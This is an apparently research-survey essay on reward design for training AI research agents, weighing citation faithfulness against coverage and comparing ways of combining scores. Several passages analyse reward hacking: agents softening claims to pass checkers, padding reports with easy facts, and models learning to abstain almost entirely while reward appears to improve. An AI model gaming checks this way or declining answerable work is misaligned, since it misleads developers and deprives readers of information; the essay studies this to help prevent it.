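The agent can also soften a claim instead of stating it exactly or leaving it out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that its source supports "the charge cut traffic by 18%" and a 95% chance that it supports "the charge cut traffic". If a supported claim earns 1 and an unsupported claim loses 3, the expected reward is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 for the exact claim, 0 for omission, and 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8 for the softer claim.

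If a checker gives both sentences the same credit, the softer version has the higher expected reward at any penalty, because a source that supports a cut of 18% also supports a cut. A developer therefore has to reward specificity separately, for example with a rubric item that asks for the figure. In this case, the item would have to be worth more than 2.3 supported claims to make the exact version the better choice. With better evidence, the bonus could be much smaller. If the agent had read the source carefully and the exact claim had a 94% chance of being supported, an item worth 0.05 of a claim would be enough.

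Much also depends on how the checker treats sentences too vague to verify. DR Tulu's citation reward can give them full marks, as the previous section showed. The checker that Chen and colleagues use is meant to extract only verifiable claims, so a vague sentence should not affect the score. This is safer, but an agent can still fill the space with other claims. In the reply about Leon Wildes, the remark that details of his work were not readily available probably didn't affect the score, and the facts about immigration law that followed raised it.

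Softening a claim can make it more accurate. If the 18% figure comes from a seven-month trial, adding "during the trial" does this and also makes the claim more likely to pass. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) instructs research agents to take this kind of care by stating the conditions under which a finding holds, reporting disagreement between sources, and avoiding conclusive language that the sources don't justify. A judge can distinguish this from evasion by checking whether a source could still contradict something in the sentence.

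A preference score creates the opposite incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which human annotators often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Adding a preference term to the reward might therefore restore some specific claims, but it might also teach the agent to state vague claims confidently, which would do well on both scores.

### Knowing which claims to drop

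A threshold only helps if the agent has some idea of which claims will fail. Suppose it knows that about 80% of the 20 claims in the congestion draft have support, but not which ones. Every claim then has *p* = 0.8. At a penalty of 3 the agent should keep them all, and at a penalty of 9 it should delete them all, but no penalty makes it delete only the four or so that lack support.

Now suppose the agent can sort the claims roughly, into 12 with a 95% chance of support and eight with a 57.5% chance. At a penalty of 3 per unsupported claim, deleting the eight raises its expected score from 4 to 9.6. On average, this removes 3.4 unsupported claims but also 4.6 supported ones, more than a quarter of the supported total.

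Training can even lead a model to decline almost every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained models to answer or decline short factual questions, with a penalty for wrong answers. If the questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, including when it would be right. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no reward signal to learn from. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model fades at the same rate, so nothing pulls the model back toward answering.

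In runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, measured on 500 questions that the model could answer reliably. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The average reward rises towards zero during this collapse, so to a developer watching the training curve, the model would seem to be improving steadily. In a single run with a larger model, the tendency to answer came back, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

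Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose, and their models made one choice per question, whereas a research agent makes many per report. Their result therefore shows what can happen, not how often it does. But the congestion draft at a penalty of 9 has the same structure, since replacing it with a blank page raises the score from −20 to 0.

They also found that GRPO can cancel the penalty the developer chose, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that seven of eight responses abstain and earn 0, while one answers. If the answer is right and earns 1, its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong and earns −9, the standard deviation is nine times larger, so its advantage is −2.65. The error is therefore penalized as if it had earned −1, and the confidence needed to justify answering falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Research agents'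 reports usually differ in many ways within a group, so the effect should be weaker for them.

Telling the model the threshold is not a reliable alternative, at least for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short questions, using the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have risen. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be correct, they barely responded to the threshold.

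An agent that drops more claims after a developer adds a penalty may have learned to say less in general. The developer needs to check how many of the deleted claims had support.

### Stating a confidence for each claim

A fixed penalty also builds one confidence threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes this limitation in TruthRL, whose penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Someone checking a drug interaction probably wants a higher threshold than someone looking for ideas.

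Che and colleagues propose separating the two decisions. During training, the model always answers and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The developer applies a threshold to *c* after training. To make the model report its confidence honestly, they use the Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.70 for a stated confidence of 1.

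The Brier score alone isn't enough, because it rewards certainty of any kind. An answer that is 5% likely to be right, stated at 5%, scores about 0.95 on average, while an even chance stated at 50% scores only 0.75. A model could gain by getting hard questions reliably wrong. To prevent this, Che and colleagues add a reward for correct answers, with a weight above 1. In their experiments with the smaller model, coverage (here the share of questions answered) rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 and accuracy from 0.43 to 0.69. However, they read confidence from the model's internal state and did not test confidence stated in words. They also warn that the guarantee weakens if a judge gives credit for hedged text.

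This approach in effect trains the model on many penalties at once. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that, apart from constant offsets, confidence rewards that a model can't exploit by misreporting its confidence are weighted mixtures of keep-or-drop rules at different thresholds.

In a report, the agent also chooses which claims to make, so it could also cheat by filling the report with obvious facts marked as certain, which would earn it an excellent confidence score. A developer would still need a coverage score to prevent that.

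Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built a research agent that puts a confidence score after many of the statements in its reports. They count scores above 6 as high and below 4 as low. They trained part of the model to update the agent's confidence as it searches and reads. Readers can then set their own threshold for trusting a claim, and the agent can keep a doubtful claim and still be honest about it.

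It is less clear whether the scores mean anything. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy on a question-answering benchmark, and their system had a normalized error of 0.34, against 0.36 for the next-best model. The difference is small, and the benchmark doesn't test claims in reports. The researchers write that the agent gives higher confidence to claims with objective evidence, such as figures. But in their sample report on famous investors, a specific figure for Coca-Cola's share of Warren Buffett's portfolio gets a 3, while a general statement about the simplicity and integrity of another investor's strategy gets an 8.

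In the paper's example search, the agent sees a one-sentence summary of the investor's principles in its results and reports a confidence of 3. It then opens the document, which contains exactly the same sentence, and reports 8. One example can't establish a pattern, but this one suggests that the score may partly reflect the act of opening a document rather than the evidence in it.

A developer could correct such scores afterwards by comparing them with a checker's verdicts. Moon tried this with short answers, recalibrating the models' confidence and applying the threshold outside the model. It worked well at a threshold of 0.5 when the calibration and test questions came from the same set. When they came from different sets, it did worse at 0.75 than offering the models the option to abstain. A research agent gets questions on many subjects, so it would probably have the same problem.

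### Searching again

An agent that can search has a better option than keeping or dropping a doubtful claim. Suppose one more search would settle whether the claim has support. With probability *p* the agent finds support and earns 1, and otherwise it drops the claim and earns 0, so searching is worth *p*, not counting the resources it uses. Without the search, the agent can expect at most the larger of 0 and *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). The search therefore adds the smaller of *p* and *k*(1 − *p*).

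With a penalty of 3, checking a claim is worth 0.75 of a supported claim when *p* is 0.75, but only 0.06 when *p* is 0.98 and 0.1 when *p* is 0.1. Checking is most valuable for claims at the threshold, where keeping and dropping are equally good. A small change in the penalty would also add or remove these claims. If the agent has searches left and uses them on these claims, a higher penalty should lead to more checking, which should limit the loss of coverage.

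The agent has to be able to search for more evidence while it trains. If it has used all ten of its tool calls, or if the developer trains only the writing step on a fixed set of search results, a penalty can only teach it to drop or soften claims. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' model, which answers from memory; they leave search to future work. Experiments on such models may therefore overstate how much coverage a research agent has to give up for the same gain in faithfulness.

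## Combining the scores into one reward

A developer who measures faithfulness and coverage separately has to choose a formula that combines them into one reward. The choice matters most when no report is best at both. Suppose the agent writes four reports answering the congestion question. Report A is the longest and scores 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.90 for coverage. Report C is the shortest and supports every claim, but scores only 0.30 for coverage. B and D fall in between. The table shows each report's reward under five formulas, with the highest in bold.

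| Report | Faithfulness | Coverage | Sum, faithfulness weight 0.6 | Sum, faithfulness weight 0.7 | Product | Product, faithfulness cubed | Coverage, if faithfulness is at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.780** | 0.760 | **0.630** | 0.309 | 0 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.520 | **0.333** | **0.65** |
| C | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.720 | **0.790** | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
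| D | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.45 |

Many developers would probably prefer B, because three in ten of A's claims lack support, and C and D leave out more than half of a good answer.

### The weighted sum

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe adding the scores as the usual approach in reinforcement learning with several rewards:

reward = *w* × faithfulness + (1 − *w*) × coverage

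Under the formula, a gain of 0.1 in faithfulness offsets a loss of 0.1 × *w*/(1 − *w*) in coverage, which is 0.1 when *w* is a half and 0.2 when *w* is two thirds. Any improvement in either score raises the reward, so the agent nearly always has something to learn from.

Moving from A to C gains 0.30 in faithfulness and loses 0.60 in coverage, so the two score equally when the weight on faithfulness, *w*, is two thirds. A scores highest below that weight, and C scores highest above it. B and D never score highest, because B beats A only when *w* is above 0.714 and D beats A only above 0.692, while C beats B above 0.636 and D above 0.6. A developer who raises *w* gradually, hoping for a slightly more careful agent each time, gets the longest report up to two thirds and the shortest one after that.

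A straight line on a graph from A to C would pass through a coverage of 0.70 at B's level of faithfulness. B's coverage is only 0.65, which puts it below the line, and no weighted sum can rank a report below that line first. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the general limitation in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, where they explain that fixed weights miss any part of a trade-off curve that bends inwards. If B's coverage were 0.75, it would score highest at weights between 0.60 and 0.69. The developer doesn't know the shape of the curve in advance.

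GRPO makes the jump sharper. A's advantage is +1.63 at a weight of 0.6, but at 0.7 it falls to −0.56 and C's is +1.67. The four rewards at 0.7 differ by at most 0.035, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns a small lead into a large advantage. B gets some credit at lower weights because its reward is still above the group's average, but at equal weights its advantage is only +0.22, against +1.53 for A.

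### The product and the harmonic mean

A developer can multiply the scores instead, or take their harmonic mean, which is the formula behind F1@K:

- product = faithfulness × coverage
- harmonic mean = 2 × faithfulness × coverage / (faithfulness + coverage)

Both formulas give a low reward if either score is very low, so an agent can't earn much with a perfectly faithful report that says almost nothing. C gets 0.30 from the product and 0.46 from the harmonic mean. But A ranks first under both, because its lower score of 0.70 is still fairly high. Neither formula sets a minimum for faithfulness.

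Raising faithfulness to a power makes the product more flexible. Report A scores highest at a power of 1, B at 3, D at 3.5 and C at 4, so every report in the group comes first at some power. But B comes first only between about 2.4 and 3.1, and a developer would have to find that range by experiment.

Multiplication also makes the gain from raising one score depend on the other. An extra 0.1 of faithfulness adds 0.09 to A's reward but only 0.03 to C's, and a report with no coverage gets no reward however faithful it is. Rubric scores like DR Tulu's can also be negative. With a rubric score of −0.2, the product is −0.18 when faithfulness is 0.9 and −0.10 when it is 0.5, so the agent would gain by supporting fewer claims. A developer who multiplies should first raise negative scores to zero, although the reports with those scores would then all get the same reward.

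### A floor under faithfulness

A gate pays for coverage only if the report is faithful enough:

reward = coverage if faithfulness ≥ floor, otherwise 0

With a floor of 0.80, B scores highest. Coverage cannot make up for falling below the floor, which is probably what most people mean when they say a report must be reliable first.

The weakness is the sudden drop at the floor, which is exactly where B scores. If its report has 20 claims, each verdict moves faithfulness by 0.05, so one mistaken rejection cuts the reward from 0.65 to 0. The gate also favours short reports when the agent's claims are supported less often than the floor requires. If each claim has a 70% chance of support, a report with five claims reaches 0.80 about 53% of the time, while a report with 20 claims does so only 24% of the time. Below the floor, faithfulness scores of 0.75 and 0.10 earn the same reward, so the agent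 gets no credit for partial progress. Above it, the agent has no reason to improve its faithfulness.

Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems using two reward terms, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Brevity was much easier to learn, and the models' accuracy fell early in training while they learned it. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit. The researchers then added a gate, which rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. With GRPO, accuracy on a hard competition benchmark rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks, and far more answers ran over the limit. With the gate, however, changing the weight had a steady, predictable effect.

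Their gate makes the reward for the easier objective depend on the harder one. For a research agent, faithfulness is arguably the easier objective, since deleting claims raises it. The same reasoning would suggest rewarding faithfulness only in reports that reach a minimum coverage. With a coverage floor of 0.60 and equal weights, C and D would lose all of their faithfulness reward. That would remove the incentive to delete claims, but A would still rank first.

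### An all-or-nothing check

The strictest gate allows no errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that answer without searching. A checker retrieved web documents related to each answer and gave a reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicted them, and 0 otherwise. The researchers compared this binary reward with VeriScore, a continuous reward that checks claims one at a time, and with a judge's rating of overall quality.

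Their main measure of usefulness was AlpacaEval, a benchmark that gives a win rate adjusted for length. The results for the larger model were:

| Reward | Incorrect claims in long answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of ten usefulness benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Judge's quality rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Continuous (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
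| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward removed slightly more errors than the continuous one and lowered the win rate by 0.8 points instead of 12.5. On a set of biographies, the average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The smaller model's win rate rose from 41.7 to 43.0 under the all-or-nothing reward and fell to 38.4 under the continuous one.

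One plausible reason is that an answer without contradictions already earns the full reward, so the model gains nothing by padding it with safe facts or making it vaguer. Models trained with the continuous reward did both. But the penalty for drifting from the original model also protected usefulness. When that penalty was weak, the all-or-nothing reward produced very short answers and a lower win rate. The researchers also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any usefulness benchmark, which would help to keep the scores stable, though it evidently didn't do so under the continuous reward. A pass mark wasn't enough by itself either, since usefulness still fell when they gave a reward of 1 for a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

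This is good evidence that the form of a factuality reward can affect usefulness more than its strictness does. It is weaker evidence about research agents. The checker penalises only contradictions, so the congestion draft's claim about London's starting date would pass even though the cited page doesn't mention the date. Research reports are also much longer. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a 100-claim report passes only 0.6% of the time. With eight reports per question, about 95% of questions would have no passing report, and the agent would learn nothing from them.

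### A penalty that adjusts itself

A developer can set a target for average faithfulness and let the training procedure find the penalty that reaches it:

- reward = coverage + λ × (faithfulness − target)
- after each step, new λ = λ + *s* × (target − average faithfulness), with a minimum of 0

The step size *s* controls how fast the penalty weight λ changes. Suppose the faithfulness target is 0.80, λ is 1 and *s* is 5. If the reports' average faithfulness is 0.72, λ rises to 1.4, and if it is 0.88, λ falls to 0.6. The developer chooses a level of faithfulness, which is easier to justify than a weight. The penalty also rises again automatically if citations get worse.

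*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists optimising one objective under a limit on another among the classical remedies for the gaps that weighted sums leave. The adjustable penalty only partly closes those gaps, because at any given moment it is itself a weighted sum, with *w* = λ/(1 + λ). In the four-report group, A scores highest when λ is below 2 and C scores highest when it is above 2. The penalty would therefore tend to stay near 2, and the agent would write reports like A about two thirds of the time and reports like C the rest. Average faithfulness would be 0.80 and average coverage 0.70, which is better than B's 0.65. But each reader gets a single report, and for about two thirds of them it would be one in which three claims in ten lack support.

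If the agent can't reach the target at all, λ keeps rising until coverage hardly counts. A cap on λ prevents this, and if λ stays at the cap, the target may be too high.

### Negative rubric items

Faithfulness can also enter the reward as a fault in the rubric. If the positive weights add up to 10 and the fault has a weight of −*n*, then

reward = coverage − (*n*/10) × judge's mark for the fault

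Suppose the fault is "makes claims that its sources don't support", and the judge marks A at 1 for this fault, B and D at 0.5, and C at 0. With a weight of −4, A has the highest reward, 0.50. With −6, B has the highest, 0.35, while A and C both get 0.30. B leads only for weights between −5 and −7, and D never leads because it gets the same mark as B and covers less.

A negative item can target the errors that matter most, such as a central finding with no source. The agent also can't dilute such an error by adding easy true claims, as it can when faithfulness is scored as a percentage. But the penalty has a maximum, so once a report reaches it, further unsupported claims add no penalty and each could still earn coverage. The judge also needs to see the sources.

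### How much a weight really counts

Two terms with equal weights can have very unequal influence. Because GRPO learns only from differences within a group, a term that hardly varies there hardly affects training. A term's influence is roughly

effective weight = stated weight × standard deviation of the term within the group

Suppose the developer gives faithfulness and coverage a weight of 0.5 each. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.02 for faithfulness and 0.20 for coverage, their effective weights are 0.01 and 0.10, so faithfulness has a tenth of the influence. A report that is one standard deviation better on faithfulness and one worse on coverage loses 0.09. To give the two equal influence, the developer would need weights of about 0.91 for faithfulness and 0.09 for coverage. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, also warns that terms with high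 variance can dominate a summed reward even when the other terms have substantial weight.

Effective weights also change during training, even though the stated weights are fixed. As an agent learns to cite properly, its reports differ less in faithfulness, so the faithfulness term loses influence. DR Tulu's check for invented citation IDs is the extreme case. Losing influence isn't always a problem, because a skill that every report shows needs less teaching. But if coverage still varies a lot, the reward does little to stop the agent from giving up a little faithfulness for a lot of coverage.

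### Normalising each score first

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, makes each score's influence match its stated weight. It normalizes each score separately by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then takes a weighted sum of the normalized scores and rescales the sums across all the questions in the training step.

In the four-report group, coverage varies about twice as much as faithfulness, with standard deviations of 0.225 and 0.112, so GRPO with equal weights clearly favours A. Before the final rescaling, GDPO gives A +0.10, B −0.11, C +0.12 and D −0.11. The two scores nearly cancel, which seems right for a group where every gain on one comes with a loss on the other. Groups where one report is better on both scores produce much larger values, so most of the learning comes from them. But GDPO still takes a weighted sum within each group,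 and B and D still don't come first.

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO also loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and the model writes two responses. GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether the total rewards are 2 and 0 or 1 and 0, whereas GDPO gives it twice as much in the first case. Another of their examples is less convincing. Three responses each have a total reward of 1, but two get it from one reward and the third from the other. Liu and colleagues correctly say that the normalised terms differ, but these cancel exactly when added with equal weights, so GDPO doesn't distinguish the responses either.

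GDPO beat GRPO in most comparisons. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO also benefited more from the gate on brevity. Adding the gate raised accuracy on the hard maths benchmark from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. None of these experiments included a faithfulness score or a research agent. The nearest case is *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which uses GDPO to train an agent that answers questions with a search engine.

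Normalising faithfulness scores can amplify noise. Suppose four reports of 20 claims score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. The last one differs by a single verdict, which could be a judge's mistake, but its normalised score is −1.73. It would get the same score if none of its claims were supported and the other three reports were perfect. Adding a constant such as 0.05 to the standard deviation before dividing would shrink the first penalty to −0.52 but the second only to −1.55.

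### Comparing reports score by score

*GD²PO* (2026) extends GDPO by removing responses whose scores conflict. Its strict rule drops any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. A softer rule drops only those whose scores largely cancel. In the four-report group, A and B are above average on coverage and below it on faithfulness, and C and D are the reverse, so the strict rule would drop all four. That avoids an update based on conflicting scores, but the agent learns nothing from this group about how to balance the two aims.

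Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, found that the filter is also unstable. When they kept a response fixed and enlarged its group from four responses to 64, the decision to drop it changed in 16% of cases with two rewards and in 27% with three. In the two-reward setting, 88% of the dropped responses were clearly better or worse than at least one other response in the group.

GPDPO uses those comparisons. One response Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. For each such pair that includes a dropped response, GPDPO adds a training term that makes the dominating response more likely relative to the other. Pareto dominance needs no weights, because a gain on one score never makes up for a loss on another.

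No report in the four-report group dominates another, so GPDPO would add nothing there. If the agent also wrote a fifth report with 0.75 for faithfulness and 0.60 for coverage, B would dominate it and A, C and D would not. Only B would then gain from the comparison, and no weighted sum of the scores would give it that gain. The method can therefore train an agent to avoid reports that are worse on every score, but it can't determine how much coverage the agent should give up for faithfulness.

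In a test on tool calls, with rewards for correctness and for longer reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% accuracy when trained with GPDPO and 62.5% with GD²PO. The difference is about 15 of the 597 questions, and each method was run only once, so the gain may be partly luck. When Xu and colleagues ranked the pairs by total reward instead of dominance, accuracy was 61.8%, which is some evidence that dominance matters, not just the extra comparisons.

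### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are inefficient because some objectives stop improving early but keep their full share of the training signal. They propose two ways to adjust the reward during training.

One method uses hypervolume, which for two scores is the area that the best results so far cover on a graph of one score against the other. If the agent has produced A, C and D, then adding B increases this area by 0.02, even though B never has the highest weighted sum. After each training step, the method measures the increase and multiplies the next step's rewards by 0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(increase). This multiplier is 0.5 when the area has not grown and approaches 2 after a large increase.

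This multiplies the whole reward, so it doesn't change the balance between the objectives. Under standard GRPO, it shouldn't change anything, because every response in a group gets the same multiplier, which cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the GRPO experiments, which used maths problems and rewarded accuracy, brevity and clarity, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 under one set of weights and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 under another. Differences of that size could easily be noise. With REINFORCE, an older training method in which the multiplier can matter, the approach improved all three averages under two of the three sets of weights.

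The other method does shift weight between objectives, based on how much learning on each one contributes to overall performance, which it estimates from the training gradients. Lu and colleagues report that it beat all three fixed-weight baselines on the same maths task. For a research agent, moving weight away from an objective because it has stopped improving is risky, as the drop in DR Tulu's citation quality suggested.

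### A test with faithfulness as an objective

Chen, Li and colleagues measured faithfulness directly, though in models that summarise single Reddit posts without searching. Their method, RACO, learns from fixed pairs of better and worse summaries instead of a reward score. Each objective has its own pairs, which are used to calculate a gradient, a change to the model that would improve that objective. A weighted average of the gradients can improve one objective while making the other worse. RACO corrects the average towards a change that helps both, and limits how far the correction can favour an objective with a small weight.

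In a small worked example in the paper, the correction reduces the trade-off between two directly opposed objectives but doesn't remove it. The objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After 100 steps with the plain weighted average, the loss on the low-weight objective has risen from 1.41 to 2.87. With RACO it has risen only to 2.19, but the loss on the high-weight objective is 0.12, compared with 0.06 with the plain average.

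The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model with several weightings of the objectives, and plotted summary quality against faithfulness on 2,000 posts. In both models, RACO's curve was better overall than those of two weighted methods. Its advantage was largest at the most uneven weightings, such as 0.8 and 0.2, where the larger model did better on both quality and faithfulness. The same model therefore reached different trade-offs depending on how the objectives were combined, so a poor curve from a weighted sum doesn't show the best the model can do.

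RACO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its curves suggest. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the method settles at a point where small changes no longer reduce the weighted loss, but ordinary training on a weighted sum would also stop at such a point. Any advantage must come from reaching a better one, and they don't claim that RACO reaches the best.

The measurements are also rough. The quality judge was built on GPT-2 and the faithfulness judge on BART, both small models by current standards. The human preferences behind the quality objective already reflected accuracy and coverage, so the two objectives overlap. A research agent can also often avoid the trade-off by searching again, which a summariser working from one source cannot do.

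## Weights that developers have published

O-Researcher, AgentCPM-Report, DR Tulu and MindDR all come with fairly detailed accounts of their rewards. *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes MindDR, which divides the work between a planner, a searcher and a report writer. The team trained the searcher and the writer with different rewards.

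| System and training stage | Reward terms and stated weights | Check on citations | Basis for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Researcher | Report quality 0.6, tool use 0.2, format 0.2 | None | No comparison in the main text |
| AgentCPM-Report, single actions | For writing: basic properties, quality, faithfulness, citation precision; no weights given | Claims must agree with their citations; one invented citation sets citation precision to zero | No comparison of weights |
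| AgentCPM-Report, whole reports | Comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following, readability; a model writes the weights for each question | None | No comparison of weights |
| MindDR, searching | At the start: tool use 0.6, format 0.3, key facts found 0.1, correct answer 0 | None | Weights shift as the agent reaches set thresholds |
| MindDR, writing | Report quality, plus citation and format terms with adjustable weights; no values given | Number and relevance of citations | The team advises setting them from observed error rates |
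| DR Tulu | Rubric score, citations, searching, format; no weights given with the definitions | Support for each claim, for part of the run | One comparison with and without the citation reward |

O-Researcher gives the only complete set of published weights for scoring a finished report, and none of them is for faithfulness. For DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues give the formula for each of the four reward terms and refer readers to their code for the details. Their list of training settings even includes the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model (0.001), but not the weights for combining the four terms.

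### What a stated weight buys

Even a published weight gives only a rough idea of how much a term matters. O-Researcher's tool-use term depends on *N*, the smaller of the number of searches the agent ran and the number of pages it opened. The term is 0 when *N* is 2 or less, rises in equal steps to 1 when *N* is 8, and drops to −1 when *N* is above 8.

If the quality score runs from 0 to 1, each step up in *N* adds 0.2/6, or 0.033, to the reward, as much as a quality gain of 0.056. Going from eight to nine lowers the reward by 0.4, which only a quality gain of 0.67 would make up for. Near the limit, then, the term with a weight of 0.2 can easily outweigh the one with 0.6. The limit also doesn't stop an agent that opens eight pages from running 40 searches and still getting the full tool score. According to *O-Researcher*, searches rose gradually during training and page visits rose more,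 as one would expect if page visits were usually the smaller number.

The format term is 1 if the agent closes all its tags and marks its final answer, and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues found that DR Tulu's format reward reached its maximum early and contributed little after that. If the same happened with O-Researcher, a fifth of the stated weight soon had little effect on training. The choice of questions probably strengthened the quality term as well. The O-Researcher team had the agent answer each candidate question eight times and discarded questions on which all the answers scored high or all scored low. That left questions on which the scores varied, and in GRPO a term that varies more has more influence.

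The same problem is clearer in MindDR's searching stage, because its reward terms have different ranges. The tool-use term gives 0.1 for a successful call, −0.1 for an isolated failure and −0.2 for a repeated one, averaged over the agent's steps. The format term works similarly. The key-facts term runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of intermediate facts needed for the answer, such as names, that appear in the agent's reasoning or search results.

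| Term | Starting weight | Range of the term | Largest effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Format | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Key facts found | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.10 |

The weight on tool use is six times the weight on finding key facts, but its largest possible effect on the reward is less than twice as big. For an agent that already uses its tools well, finding key facts matters more. One isolated failure in ten calls lowers the reward by 0.012, while finding one more of five key facts raises it by 0.02. A developer who copied these weights into a reward whose terms all ran from 0 to 1 would train a very different agent.

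The Li Auto team then changes the weights during training. Once tool calls become reliable, the team shifts some of their weight to key facts, and later makes the correct answer the dominant term, with a weight of at most 0.5. This seems fairly safe for tool use, because an agent that forgot how to call its tools would find fewer facts and get fewer answers right, so the remaining terms would penalise it. Citations usually lack this protection, because a report can lose its accurate citations and still get a good quality score.

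### Quality scores that miss bad citations

O-Researcher, MindDR's report writer and the last stage of AgentCPM-Report all take their main reward from scores for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. These are the quality dimensions of DeepResearch Bench, on which all three teams then report results. None of the three rewards includes the benchmark's separate score for citation accuracy.

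The results that *O-Researcher* gives for other systems show how much this leaves out.

| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OAgents-DR | 50.76 | 36.98 |
| WebWeaver | 50.62 | 78.25 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 46.98 | 77.96 |
| GPT-5 | 46.77 | 32.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.67 | 93.68 |

OAgents-DR and WebWeaver have almost the same quality score, but WebWeaver's citations support their claims about twice as often. OpenAI's agent and GPT-5 show a similar contrast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the best citations of the five and the lowest quality score. These results suggest that a judge's scores on these four dimensions barely reflect citation quality, so training an agent on them would do little to make its citations accurate. They don't establish that better citations make a report worse, because they compare different systems.

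The overlap with the benchmark also makes improvements harder to interpret. AgentCPM-Report was trained with one judge model, Qwen3-32B, and tested with another, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its gain doesn't come only from fitting a single judge, but both judges used the same criteria. On DeepConsult, a set of business questions, a third judge compared its reports with those of OpenAI's agent, and its win rate rose from 54.2% after imitation training to 57.6% at the end of training. That is better evidence that readers might prefer the reports, though this judge's criteria don't include citations either.

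### Two ways to reward citations

AgentCPM-Report's developers did reward faithfulness, in a stage that trained one action at a time. For writing, the agent produced a single paragraph, and its reward had four parts:

- **Basic properties.** The paragraph should have 100 to 2,000 tokens and at most 12 citations, and it should be in the right language.
- **Quality.** A judge marks relevance, coverage, depth and novelty from 1 to 5.
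- **Faithfulness.** The factual claims should agree with the citations.
- **Citation precision.** The citations should match those in a reference.

Despite its name, citation precision uses the F1 formula. Suppose the reference cites four documents and the agent cites five, of which three match. The agent's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its score is 0.67. But if either of the other two citations is invented, the score is zero. *AgentCPM-Report* gives no weights for the four parts. If they counted equally, the invented citation would lower the paragraph's reward by 0.17. An invented citation wouldn't reduce DR Tulu's citation reward to zero. If a report makes five fully supported claims with one citation each, replacing one citation with an invented ID lowers the reward from 1 to 0.80. The ID check accounts for 0.08 of that drop, and the claim's loss of evidence accounts for 0.12.

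A strict rule is easier to justify for a paragraph than for a whole report. If the agent gets each citation ID right 99% of the time, a paragraph with 12 citations passes 89% of the time, while a report with 80 passes only 45% of the time. A program can also detect invented IDs without a judge, so the penalty should rarely fall on a paragraph that has none.

When the reward depends on matching a reference, the agent loses marks for citing a better source than the reference does. The agent searches a local database of about 2.86 million documents, of which 2.71 million are abstracts of scientific papers and the rest are model-written summaries of web pages. The faithfulness check can miss errors because a paragraph can agree perfectly with a summary that misstates the page.

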